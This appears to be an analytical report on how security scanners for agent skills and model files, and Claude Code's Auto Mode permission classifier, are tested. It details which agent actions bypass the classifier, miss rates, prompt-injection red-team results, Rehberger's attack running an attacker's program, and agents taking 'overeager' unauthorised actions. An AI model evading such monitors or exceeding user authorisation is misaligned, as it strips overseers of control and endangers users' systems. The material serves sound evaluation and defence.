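SkillSpector looks by far the best under the first definition and the worst under the second. A vendor could quote either column as "sensitivity", so the figure means little unless the vendor also defines the target.

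The silver labels are circular as well. ClawScan's model receives SkillSpector's findings before it gives a verdict, so the 74.8% partly measures how often ClawScan follows SkillSpector. Ransohoff and Feinstein criticised the same fault in medical studies. Even without that direct link, two language models may make the same errors when classifying skills as dangerous. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this shared mechanism, ask others not to treat the labels as ground truth, and propose that people review the disputed cases.

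Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did not use silver labels as ground truth in *MaliciousSkillBench*. They collected 182,699 records from 13 public sources, and 169,676 of those had only silver labels. Their final benchmark has 9,740 skills, with labels based on stronger evidence such as human review, observed behaviour or an attack that researchers had inserted. They also left out 34 skills that some sources had labelled malicious and others harmless.

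### How Xiong and Zhang checked the scanners

Xiong and Zhang built their reference standard from human judgments, in five steps.

1. They started with the 61,990 listings that had a verdict from all three scanners. They kept a listing only if its latest version matched a copy in an archive from 20 March 2026 and every file was present and identical, so that reviewers would see the same files as the scanners. This left 276 skills, of which at least one scanner had flagged 122 and none had flagged 154.
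2. They divided the 122 flagged skills into seven groups, one for each combination of scanners that had flagged them. They divided the other 154 into three groups according to how many signs of privileged access the files contained.
3. They drew a random sample of 180 skills, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged, with at least one from every group.
4. Two annotators, with seven and five years' experience, judged all 180 independently, without access to the scanners' output. A shared codebook told them to flag a skill if it raised a definite concern that warranted human review. Access to sensitive data or commands was not enough by itself.
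5. The annotators discussed their disagreements and settled on a final label for each skill. They flagged 69 and passed 111.

Xiong and Zhang did not check every skill, so they gave each sampled skill an inclusion weight, which is the number of skills in the pool that it represents. In an invented example, a scanner flags 20 of 100 skills. Reviewers check all 20 and agree with 15 of the flags. They check only 20 of the 80 skills that the scanner passed, and decide that 2 of them needed a flag. Each checked skill in this second group has a weight of 80 / 20 = 4.

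| | Needed a flag | Did not need a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner flagged it (weight 1) | 15 | 5 |
| Scanner passed it (weight 4) | 2 × 4 = 8 | 18 × 4 = 72 |

The estimated sensitivity is 15 / (15 + 8), or 65%. Without weights it would be 15 / 17, or 88%, because the reviewers checked fewer of the skills where misses could occur. In medicine this is called verification bias. The weights correct this bias on average, but they also make single judgments count for more. If the reviewers had found three missed skills instead of two, the estimate would have fallen to 56%.

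The correction was probably smaller in the real audit, where Xiong and Zhang sampled about two-thirds of both the flagged and the unflagged skills. The average weight was therefore about 1.5 for both, although it varied between the smaller groups.

### What the audit found

The table gives the weighted results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
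| Language model | 61.06% (52.86–70.17) | 81.28% (76.07–86.71) | 67.40% (56.14–78.15) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (16.53–27.27) | 95.38% (91.97–98.55) | 74.84% (57.25–91.94) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19.44–31.08) | 84.54% (80.95–87.72) | 50.74% (38.92–62.55) |

The language-model scanner found far more of the skills that needed review, but it also raised more false alarms than static analysis. The precision intervals for these two scanners overlap, so the audit does not show which one's flags are more reliable. A flag from VirusTotal was weak evidence, since by the odds formula it multiplied the odds that a skill needed review by only about 1.6.

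The annotators judged that 24.16% by weight of the skills no scanner had flagged, or about 37 of the 154, needed a flag.

Combining the scanners would not have helped much. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills should have been flagged. An operator who acted on a flag from any scanner would have caught about 65% of them, compared with 61% for the language-model scanner alone. The share of flags that were false alarms would have risen from about 33% to 43%.

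The intervals describe uncertainty about the 276 skills in the pool, not the whole registry. The pool is 0.4% of the listings that all three scanners covered, and Xiong and Zhang selected it because they could reproduce the evidence exactly. It contains no skill version published after 20 March, though the registry kept growing for months. The share flagged by at least one scanner was 44% in the pool and 39% in the larger set, so the two are similar in that respect but may differ in others.

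A "flag" in this audit also means "needs review" and covers concerns about privacy, money and data integrity, so the 24.16% is not an estimate of the share of skills with a clean scan that are malicious. The broad definition probably explains part of VirusTotal's low sensitivity, since antivirus engines look for malware. Two other annotators might have flagged different skills. Xiong and Zhang acknowledge that their labels are fallible and disclose that they departed from their protocol in places.

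### When the surrounding project explains a flag

Scanners usually examine a skill separately from the software project it belongs to. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether the rest of the project could explain a skill's suspicious behaviour. For example, a skill that runs system commands is less surprising in a project for managing servers.

The researchers took a random sample of skills that both Cisco's skill scanner and their own language-model analysis had flagged. They could examine 2,887 combinations of a skill and its GitHub repository, the online folder that holds a project's code. An automated analysis compared each skill with parts of the repository's documentation and code, and only 15 combinations (0.52%) remained suspicious.

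The other 99.48% of the flags were not necessarily false alarms. The 15 were skills that matched their repositories, where the repository itself looked suspicious. A harmful skill in a harmless-looking repository would not have been among them, and Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could build such repositories. The result also depends heavily on automated judgment. Two researchers tried to check 20 repositories by hand and judged the 18 that were still available to be benign. Finding no malicious repositories among 18 still leaves a 95% upper bound of about 15% on the malicious share.

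The study left out ClawHub skills because they have no linked GitHub repository, so it does not contradict Xiong and Zhang's audit. The questions also differed, since a skill from an honest project can still need review if it asks for too much access.

### Zero false alarms on generated skills

The choice of harmless skills can change a scanner's results even more. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) tested the scanner SkillFortify on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills. It caught 250 of the malicious skills and flagged none of the harmless ones. The 95% interval for its false positive rate was 0% to 1.4%.

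A program generated the harmless skills to contain no malicious behaviour. Bhardwaj warns that SkillFortify produced no false positives on them because of this construction and the reporting threshold, not because of its mathematical guarantee about a skill's permissions. Bhardwaj calls real skills a harder test, since they often run other programs and connect to the internet for good reasons.

Wang and colleagues ran SkillFortify on 2,235 harmless skills from several sources, and it flagged 45.1% of them. One of their smaller tests helps explain why this differs from Bhardwaj's result. It included 545 harmless skills, 90 from Bhardwaj's benchmark and 455 from another source. SkillFortify flagged none of the 90 but 272 of the 455, so the test reproduced Bhardwaj's finding of no false positives only on Bhardwaj's own kind of data. In the same test, the scanner caught only 25.3% of malicious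 skills, so it was more likely to flag a harmless skill than a malicious one.

Results for Cisco's scanner vary just as widely. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills that the researchers had kept out of their development data.

| Scanner | Tested by | What counted as a flag | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
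|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify | Bhardwaj | Medium severity or above | 92.6% | 0% |
| SkillFortify | Wang and colleagues | Medium severity or above | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Cisco | Wang and colleagues | High or critical severity | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Cisco | Truong-Le and colleagues | Any alert | 91% | 55% |

The two Cisco results come from different thresholds and skills. Wang and colleagues also gave every scanner only the SKILL.md file, so a scanner could not find malware in other files. They ran SkillSpector without its language model, and it caught 3.3% of malicious skills, which is weak evidence of how well it performs as ClawHub uses it.

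Two-thirds of the skills labeled harmless in Truong-Le and colleagues' full collection came from a curated list, and nobody had independently checked those skills for security problems. Some of the apparent false alarms could therefore be correct.

Their own system also runs each skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where researchers can watch what it does. Using only the skill's content, the system caught 54 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. With evidence from the sandbox added, it caught 63 malicious skills and flagged 5 harmless ones. This suggests that observing a skill in action can reduce both kinds of error, although they did not test skills designed to evade their system.

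Scanner makers sometimes build the benchmarks used to test their own scanners. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) introduces SkillTrustBench, a set of 5,520 cases, and uses it to test the scanner AI-Infra-Guard with different language models. The best models reached a "loose" F1 above 0.98 and caught nearly all the malicious skills. That result concerns a different scanner and target from Xiong and Zhang's audit, so it does not show that the scanners on ClawHub are equally accurate.

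### What a "scanned" badge should disclose

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* says that "Pass" on ClawHub means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, and warns that an audit is not a guarantee. ClawHub labels pending and failed audits separately, so indeterminate results don't look like passes. Wang and colleagues also counted failed scans separately in their benchmark, and they reported how many skills each scanner had covered.

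Some details of ClawHub's audit page could still mislead users. It hides low-confidence findings and has no separate section for static analysis. If ClawHub has no counts from VirusTotal's antivirus engines, the page displays "No VirusTotal findings", which a user could easily mistake for a clean result.

ClawHub already publishes some of the information a badge needs. For one skill, ClawHub (2026) gives the status "Pass", the scanner's name, the audit date and the skill's version. For another, ClawHub (2026) names the language model behind ClawScan's verdict.

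A badge should list each scanner's result separately, including scans that failed or never ran. It should explain what a flag means, since "contains known malware" and "needs review" call for different responses, and state which files each scanner read and whether anyone ran the skill. It could link to each scanner's error rates, with the number of skills tested, the source of the labels and the date of the test.

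An invented badge for a skill that passed might read:

> Version 1.2.0 was scanned on 3 June 2026. None of the 62 VirusTotal engines found malware. The static analysis scan failed. The language-model review found no concerns in SKILL.md but did not cover the scripts. Nobody has run this skill or reviewed it by hand.

This is longer than "Pass", but it lets a user see that one scan failed and that the scanners checked the scripts only for known malware.

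## Scanners for model files: what a clean result covers

People often share AI models as pickles, the format in which the programming language Python saves objects. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. Some of these instructions import a function and run it. In a harmless model, they put the parts back together, but an attacker can use them to run commands on the computer of anyone who loads the file.

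Safer formats exist, such as SafeTensors, which stores only the model's numerical weights. But in March 2025, about 44.9% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, still contained pickles. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickles in 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. This figure covers only new repositories, so it doesn't show how many old pickles people still download.

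### How scanners decide

A denylist scanner reads the instructions in a model file without running them and flags functions on a list of dangerous ones. ModelScan works this way, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, mostly does too. A denylist misses unlisted dangerous functions and raises false alarms when a harmless model uses a listed function.

An allowlist scanner flags every function that is not on its list of permitted functions. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes one such scanner, Fickling. If Fickling flags a file that the user knows to be safe, the user can add the file's imports to the list. PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, builds its allowlist from the source code of the model's software library and enforces the list while the model loads.

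A runtime scanner loads the model and monitors what happens. Ali and Case (2026) built and tested one called ModelShield in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. It records the model's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server, and raises an alarm only if a sequence of requests matches one of 195 harmful patterns.

DITTO traces a pickle's instructions without running the risky ones, then asks a language model whether the traced steps look like normal loading or an attack.

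A clean result therefore means something different for each tool. A clean result from a denylist scanner means that the scanner detected no use of a listed function in the file. A clean result from ModelShield means that the model's behavior matched none of the listed harmful patterns during that run.

### The PickleBall test set

Kellas and colleagues published a test set of 252 files labeled harmless and 84 labeled malicious, which other researchers have reused. The files labeled harmless are popular models from 16 software libraries. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that some of these could be malicious, and reduced this risk by checking scanner warnings and inspecting unexpected functions by hand.

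The set contains 84 malicious files. Earlier research found 82 of them on Hugging Face using two scanners, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two files to get past existing scanners. The set therefore contains almost no attacks that both earlier scanners would have missed, so it probably makes detection look easier than it is.

Ali and Case report these results:

| Scanner | Malicious files flagged | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | Harmless files passed |
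|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 9 | 16 | 236 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 5 | 16 | 236 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 37 | 0 | 252 |

ModelScan detected 89.3% of the 84 malicious files, PickleScan 94.0% and ModelShield 56.0%. ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless files, which puts the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate at 1.2%. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files but also refused to load 51 of the harmless ones.

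A quarter of the test files are malicious, which is far more than on Hugging Face. Ali and Case also checked 10,000 models from public sites with four scanners that don't execute the model. Between them, the scanners flagged 565 models. Manual inspection confirmed that 8 of these were malicious, so about 99% of the flagged models were false alarms.

ModelShield caught 5 of those 8. The sample is small, but it is better evidence of ModelShield's sensitivity in real use than a more prominent result in the same paper. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models with ModelShield, found 41 malicious ones, and compared what share of them other scanners caught. ModelScan caught 29% and PickleScan 56%. ModelShield necessarily scored 100%, because the comparison included only files it had flagged.

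### Why ModelShield missed 37 files

Ali and Case examined each of the 37 misses:

| Reason | Files | Details |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful behaviour | 23 | 16 only print a message, 4 write a file to a harmless location, and 3 do something else harmless, such as opening a debugger |
| Unsuitable test computer | 9 | 5 need software packages that were not installed, and 4 are for Windows |
| Code that fails | 4 | 2 contain programming errors, and 2 need a file that is missing |
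| Wrong label | 1 | The file contains no malicious code |

They conclude that ModelShield flagged every harmful pattern it observed, which is a narrower claim than catching every harmful file. Their abstract goes too far when it says that ModelShield missed only files with no malicious behaviour at runtime. After they installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected all five files that needed them. A user who already had those packages could have been attacked by a file that ModelShield had passed.

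The 16 files that only print a message are harder to classify. Someone has planted code in them, perhaps to show that an attack is possible, but the code does no damage. Flagging them is correct for a scanner meant to find planted code but a false alarm for one meant to find harmful behaviour. These files and the harmful ones both count as malicious in the test set, so its sensitivity figures do not measure quite the same thing for ModelScan as for ModelShield.

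### None or 16 false positives

Kellas and colleagues' paper gives two different figures for ModelScan's false positives on the PickleBall files. Its results table lists 16, but a sentence in its discussion says that ModelScan "did not report false positives".

The table is almost certainly right. Its 16 false positives and 236 correct passes add up to the 252 harmless files, and Ali and Case report the same four counts for ModelScan 0.8.8. Kellas and colleagues identify their copy of ModelScan by a code commit instead of a release number, so it may not be the same version. Both papers count an alert on a harmless file as a false positive. Ali and Case trace all 16 to getattr, a common Python function that is on ModelScan's denylist although harmless models often use it. Rates published by Qin and colleagues also imply 16 false positives.

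The results for PickleScan and Fickling differ between papers. Qin and colleagues tested a larger collection that includes the PickleBall files, and their published rates imply the approximate counts below.

| Scanner | Tested by | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Ali and Case | 79 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | All | About 95 of 253 |
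| Fickling | Ali and Case | 2 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 82 of 83 | Nearly all of 253 |

PickleScan also warns about functions it doesn't recognise, and its results may differ between the two studies because they count these warnings differently. Qin and colleagues count at least some of them as flags. Ali and Case attribute some of PickleScan's misses to functions outside its list of dangerous ones, which suggests that they didn't count the warnings. Counting them would raise both detections and false alarms, as in the table. The version may matter too, because Ali and Case used PickleScan 1.0.4, while Qin and colleagues say only that they used the latest version.

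The gap for Fickling is harder to explain. Ali and Case report that Fickling could not parse some files and crashed on others, but it apparently scanned all 336 PickleBall files in Qin and colleagues' test. Neither sensitivity figure is safe to quote until someone reruns both tests with the same version and settings.

### When a label turns out to be wrong

Ali and Case agree with Qin and colleagues that one file labelled malicious, a copy of a tweet sentiment classifier, is harmless. Ali and Case keep it among the 84 malicious files and disclose the problem. Qin and colleagues remove it from the malicious group, and their totals imply that they count it as harmless. The table above therefore has both 84 and 83 malicious files.

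Moving one harmless file from the malicious set to the benign set hardly changes the results. ModelScan's sensitivity rises from 89.3% to 90.4%. PickleBall still detects every malicious file but gains a false alarm, because it blocked the harmless file for using a library that its allowlists did not cover.

Larger changes to the labels could transform ModelShield's result:

| Files counted as malicious | Detected | Sensitivity |
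|---|---|---|
| All 84, as originally labelled | 47 | 56.0% |
| 83, without the mislabelled file | 47 | 56.6% |
| 56, also without the files that fail or do no harm | 47 | 83.9% |
| The same 56, with the missing packages installed | 52 | 92.9% |

Ali and Case rightly report the lowest of these figures. The explanations for the misses are plausible, but ModelShield's developers wrote them after seeing which files their tool had missed. Removing missed files from the malicious group can only raise the tool's sensitivity. A fair review would also check the files the tool caught and those labelled harmless, since a malicious file among the 252 would currently count as a correct pass.

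A report should therefore give the result with the original labels first and the result with corrected labels beside it. It should identify each file whose label changed, give the reason, and use the corrected labels to score every tool in the comparison. The reviewers should not see any scanner's verdict, as in the audit of agent skills. Files with planted but harmless code need their own category, because moving them to either existing group would hide the disagreement about what the scanner is for.

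That disagreement also affects DITTO. With its default language model, DITTO missed no malicious files and raised an average of 7 false alarms on 959 harmless files. When Qin and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of 92 malicious files, which they describe as demonstrations that do no real harm. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. Each of DITTO's results therefore applies only to the language model used in that test.

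The comparison with other scanners also favours DITTO, because Qin and colleagues built part of the test set from files they had used to study those scanners' weaknesses. These files included 21 harmless models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe".

### Files that a scanner cannot read

Error rates can leave out the files that a scanner failed to process. Qin and colleagues calculate each tool's error rates only from the files it scanned, and report the share scanned separately. ModelScan scanned 833 of their 1,051 files. These included 83 malicious files, of which it missed 7, so its sensitivity was 91.6%. The published rates imply that it could not scan another 9 malicious files. Counting those as misses lowers its sensitivity to 82.6%.

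Ali and Case's results for another scanner, ModelAudit, show the same effect. ModelAudit caught 38 of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found, and it hung on the other 3. Its sensitivity on those models is 93% if the 3 count as misses and 100% if they are left out.

Users may never learn that a scan failed. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested the scanners on Hugging Face with the site's permission. They uploaded two malicious files in the .skops format, which none of the four scanners supported. Hugging Face displayed these results:

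| Scanner | Result for both files |
|---|---|
| PickleScan | "not a pickle" |
| ClamAV | "No issue" |
| Protect AI | "No issue" |
| JFrog | "not a model" |
| Final label | "Safe" |

Hugging Face based the final label on the most severe result from any scanner. This rule works well if at least one scanner can read the file. If none can, the most severe result is still mild, so the label reassures users even though no scanner has read the file. In the same test, one scan of another malicious file stayed in the queue, even after a second upload, and Hugging Face showed no final label. That was less informative than "scan incomplete", but at least Hugging Face did not call the file safe.

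These tests date from 2025, and Hugging Face may have changed its labels since then. Missing results were still common in Qin and colleagues' more recent study. Of 10,125 files that looked like pickles, 1,266 had no valid scan result, and at least 685 of those were actually pickles.

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said a site with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable loading a shared model. This suggests that many would take "Safe" as a reason to trust a file, although the survey did not test how people interpret a particular label.

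### A scope table for a scanner

A scanner's documentation should state what a clean result covers, and the site that displays the result should link to that statement. The example below uses Ali and Case's description of ModelShield. The last row is a recommendation.

| Item | Example entry for ModelShield |
|---|---|
| Formats parsed | 36 formats from 17 software frameworks, including pickle, PyTorch, TensorFlow, ONNX and SafeTensors |
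| Formats skipped | Any format not on the list. The published tests also left out five supported frameworks: JAX/Flax, CoreML, PaddlePaddle, MXNet and TensorRT |
| Behaviours looked for | 195 patterns seen while the model loads or runs, including data theft, remote control of the computer and ransomware |
| Behaviours outside its design | Code that does not run during the scan, code for systems other than Linux, reading a sensitive file without any further harmful step, and altered weights that make the model give bad answers |
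| Display of indeterminate results | "Not scanned: unsupported format" or "Scan incomplete", with the reason, such as a crash, a missing package or the 300-second time limit. Never "Safe" or "No issue" |

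## Claude Code's Auto Mode: zero successful attacks in a commissioned test

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer before most of these actions. Developers approved 93% of requests when Anthropic launched Auto Mode in March 2026, and 97% by August. Auto Mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks an action before it happens. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making Auto Mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the default on every plan from version 2.1.283.

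### What the classifier examines

Anthropic described the design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A probe scans the web pages, files and other material that the agent reads, and adds a warning if something looks like a planted instruction. The classifier then judges what the agent tries to do. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a wrong decision, or the output of tools, because that might contain hostile text.

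Many actions never reach the classifier. *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's documentation, gives these rules:

| Action | Does the classifier examine it? |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | No |
| Editing files in the project folder | Only for protected files, such as Git settings |
| Actions that the user's own narrow rules always allow | No, with a few exceptions |
| Shell commands, web requests and most outside tools | Yes |
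| Changing files outside the project folder | Yes |

The classifier first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower check with written reasoning that reviews only what the quick one flagged. A blocked agent can try another approach, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code treats that as a block.

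### Anthropic's error rates at launch

Anthropic published results for three sets of actions in March 2026:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

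An overeager action is an agent's attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

Nine misses out of 52 give a 95% Wilson interval of 9% to 30% for the miss rate. The true rate could also be higher for reasons the interval doesn't cover. Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same 52 actions to tune the quick check and decide what the classifier should see.

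These rates are from an early version. The classifier ran on the model Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default.

### The April 2026 stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old branches of code. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the scope or level of risk unclear. They judged 253 of the agent's actions individually.

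Auto Mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the underlying totals, which together with the published rates imply this breakdown:

| Actions | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Examined by the classifier (160) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
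| File edits that skipped the classifier (93) | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All (253) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The 51 misses in the second row were actions the classifier never received, so improving its judgment would not have prevented them. Agents often edited files directly when the usual command was unavailable, so the number of such misses depends partly on how the researchers set up the test computer.

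The first row gives more reason to worry about the classifier itself. The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it examined and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these requests a block was no evidence that the agent had acted without authorisation.

Ji and colleagues say their 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. According to Machine Heart, they set their reference standard by having another Anthropic model, Claude Opus, judge which actions were authorised and having people check its decisions. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements about a vague request.

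### The tests behind the August announcement

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) also reports a study in which a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while Auto Mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). This is good evidence that Auto Mode is safer than inattentive approval, but weaker evidence about developers working on their own code, who have more to lose, and about attacks disguised as ordinary work.

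Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% over the full collection, which included attacks Anthropic had seen. On a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

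The zero comes from a third test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It consisted of 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each with an indirect prompt injection. An attack counted as successful if it led to irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. According to Anthropic, "none of the 720 attack attempts succeeded" against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode.

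That wording doesn't specify whether the 720 attempts were for each model or for all three together. The results for a competitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, show that each model faced 720, so the three Claude models faced 2,160 in total. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate was 5.83% in the reviewed mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 19.03% with full access, which correspond to 42 and 137 successes out of 720.

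The Apollo and Trajectory Labs results are compatible because the two tests measured different things. Apollo tested whether the classifier would block a harmful action that was already in the record. In the Trajectory Labs test, an attack first had to get the agent to attempt a harmful action.

### What 720 failed attempts can prove

The 720 attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. A model that recognises a particular trick will probably do so every time, so ten runs of one scenario don't count as ten different attacks. With the 72 scenarios as the independent units, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound of 4.1% on the success rate, about ten times the 0.42% it would give if all 720 attempts were independent.

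The truth may lie between these extremes. Statisticians describe the similarity of repeated runs with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if all ten runs of a scenario always end the same way. The effective number of independent attempts is

n = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

A ρ of 0.5 gives about 131 effective attempts and an upper bound of 2.3%. Since no attack succeeded, the results contain no information about ρ, so 4.1% is the safer bound to quote. Pooling the three models doesn't lower that bound, because they all faced the same 72 scenarios.

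Repeated runs are still useful because they can reveal attacks that work only occasionally. An attack that succeeds in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs.

Evaluators should also report how many scenarios had at least one success. The 42 successes against Codex could have come from 42 scenarios with one success each, or from five scenarios, four in which every attempt succeeded and one in which two did. The overall rate is 5.83% in both cases, but an attacker with ten tries would succeed in 58% of scenarios in the first and 7% in the second.

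Neither the 0.42% nor the 4.1% covers kinds of attack that were missing from the 72 scenarios.

The test also provides little evidence of how much Auto Mode contributed. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if Auto Mode had no effect, there would be a one-in-four chance that both successes would occur in the runs without it. Auto Mode may well stop many attacks that fool the agent, but the test included almost no such attacks.

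### Rehberger's result and Anthropic's reply

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported testing three variants of an attack on Claude Code, with Opus 5 in Auto Mode. Each variant made Claude Code run an attacker's program in three or four of five runs, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Rates based on five runs are very imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval is 23% to 88% for three successes and 38% to 96% for four. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Even so, the lower limit of 23% is far above the 4.1% bound from the commissioned test.

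Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company described Auto Mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee.

That reply agrees with Anthropic's formal documents. The permission-mode documentation warns that Auto Mode "does not guarantee safety", and the August announcement says the mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Staff were much less cautious in public. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", although Wu then compared the remaining risk with that of an average human reviewer. Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar suggested that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is the combination, in one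 agent, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out.

Anthropic's advice about who should use Auto Mode also changed. In March, it wrote that Auto Mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approved every action. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, recommended using it in isolated environments. The current documentation lists the isolation needed for unattended work in Auto Mode as "None", adding that a sandbox gives extra protection. A best-effort feature is reasonable to offer, but a user who sees a 0% attack rate and is told that no isolation is needed could easily mistake it for a security boundary.

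### Why both results can be correct

The two tests used different kinds of attack. In an update to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Willison agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The 72 scenarios were all prompt injections, so they did not measure how often an attack like Rehberger's would work.

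The attacks were also developed against different targets. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and none of the models in the published results had been exposed to them before. Rehberger designed an attack around the behaviour of the product under test.

The percentages also have different denominators. The commissioned test measured how many attacks from a prepared set succeeded, while Rehberger measured how reliably a finished attack worked. His 60% to 80% leaves out any earlier designs that failed, so it doesn't mean that most attacks on Auto Mode succeed.

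In a later study, *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a program that the user asks the agent to run also destroys a file. The command looks the same whether the program is safe or dangerous, so a classifier that sees only the command has little information to judge it by. They ran Auto Mode with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so their results don't measure Anthropic's own classifier. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks. It fell to 6.9% when they replaced the classifier's usual procedure with their own system, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the same classifier model what changed.

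Wrongly blocking a command can also be dangerous. According to Willison, Claude noticed the compromise in a few of Rehberger's runs and tried to stop the malicious program, but Auto Mode blocked the command. In a false positive rate, such a block counts the same as a minor interruption.

### Static and adaptive tests

The Trajectory Labs test was static for the models it reports on, because nobody changed the attacks in response to those models or to Auto Mode. Static tests are easy to repeat and allow fair comparisons between products or versions of one product, so they can show whether an update has weakened a tool. But they measure an average over a list of attacks, and a real attacker needs only one that works.

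Adaptive attackers search for an attack that succeeds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 published defences mostly failed against such attackers, although most of the defences had reported near-zero attack success.

The outcome of an adaptive test depends on how much effort the testers put in. One success disproves a claim that a tool stops every attack, but a failure means only that those testers did not find a way through in the time they had. The report therefore needs to state who they were, how long they worked and how many attempts they made. If they succeeded, it should also state how many attempts came before the first success and how reliably the finished attack works.

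A test can be only partly adaptive. Apollo's successful attacks led Anthropic to change the classifier, but the comparison on the unseen set used the same attacks on the old and new versions. It therefore shows that the improvements carried over to new examples, but not how well the new version would resist attackers who had studied it. Wu and colleagues state explicitly that their own evaluation has a similar limit, because neither of their benchmarks contains an attacker who adapts to their system.

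### What a threat-model statement must contain

A reader can tell these situations apart only if the report states the threat model. The statement has five parts, shown here with the details that Anthropic published about the commissioned test:

| Part | What to state | Trajectory Labs' test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The outcome that counts as a successful attack | Irreversible harm, such as data theft, financial fraud or phishing for passwords |
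| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model, the tool and its rules | Not stated |
| Access | What the attacker can control and observe | Control of material that the agent reads; access to the tool's responses not stated |
| Number of tries | Attempts per target, and any limit on practice beforehand | Ten runs of each attack on each model; amount of practice on Opus 4.7 not stated |
| Freedom to adapt | Whether the attacker can change the attack after seeing the tool's response | None against the tested models; attacks optimised on Opus 4.7 |

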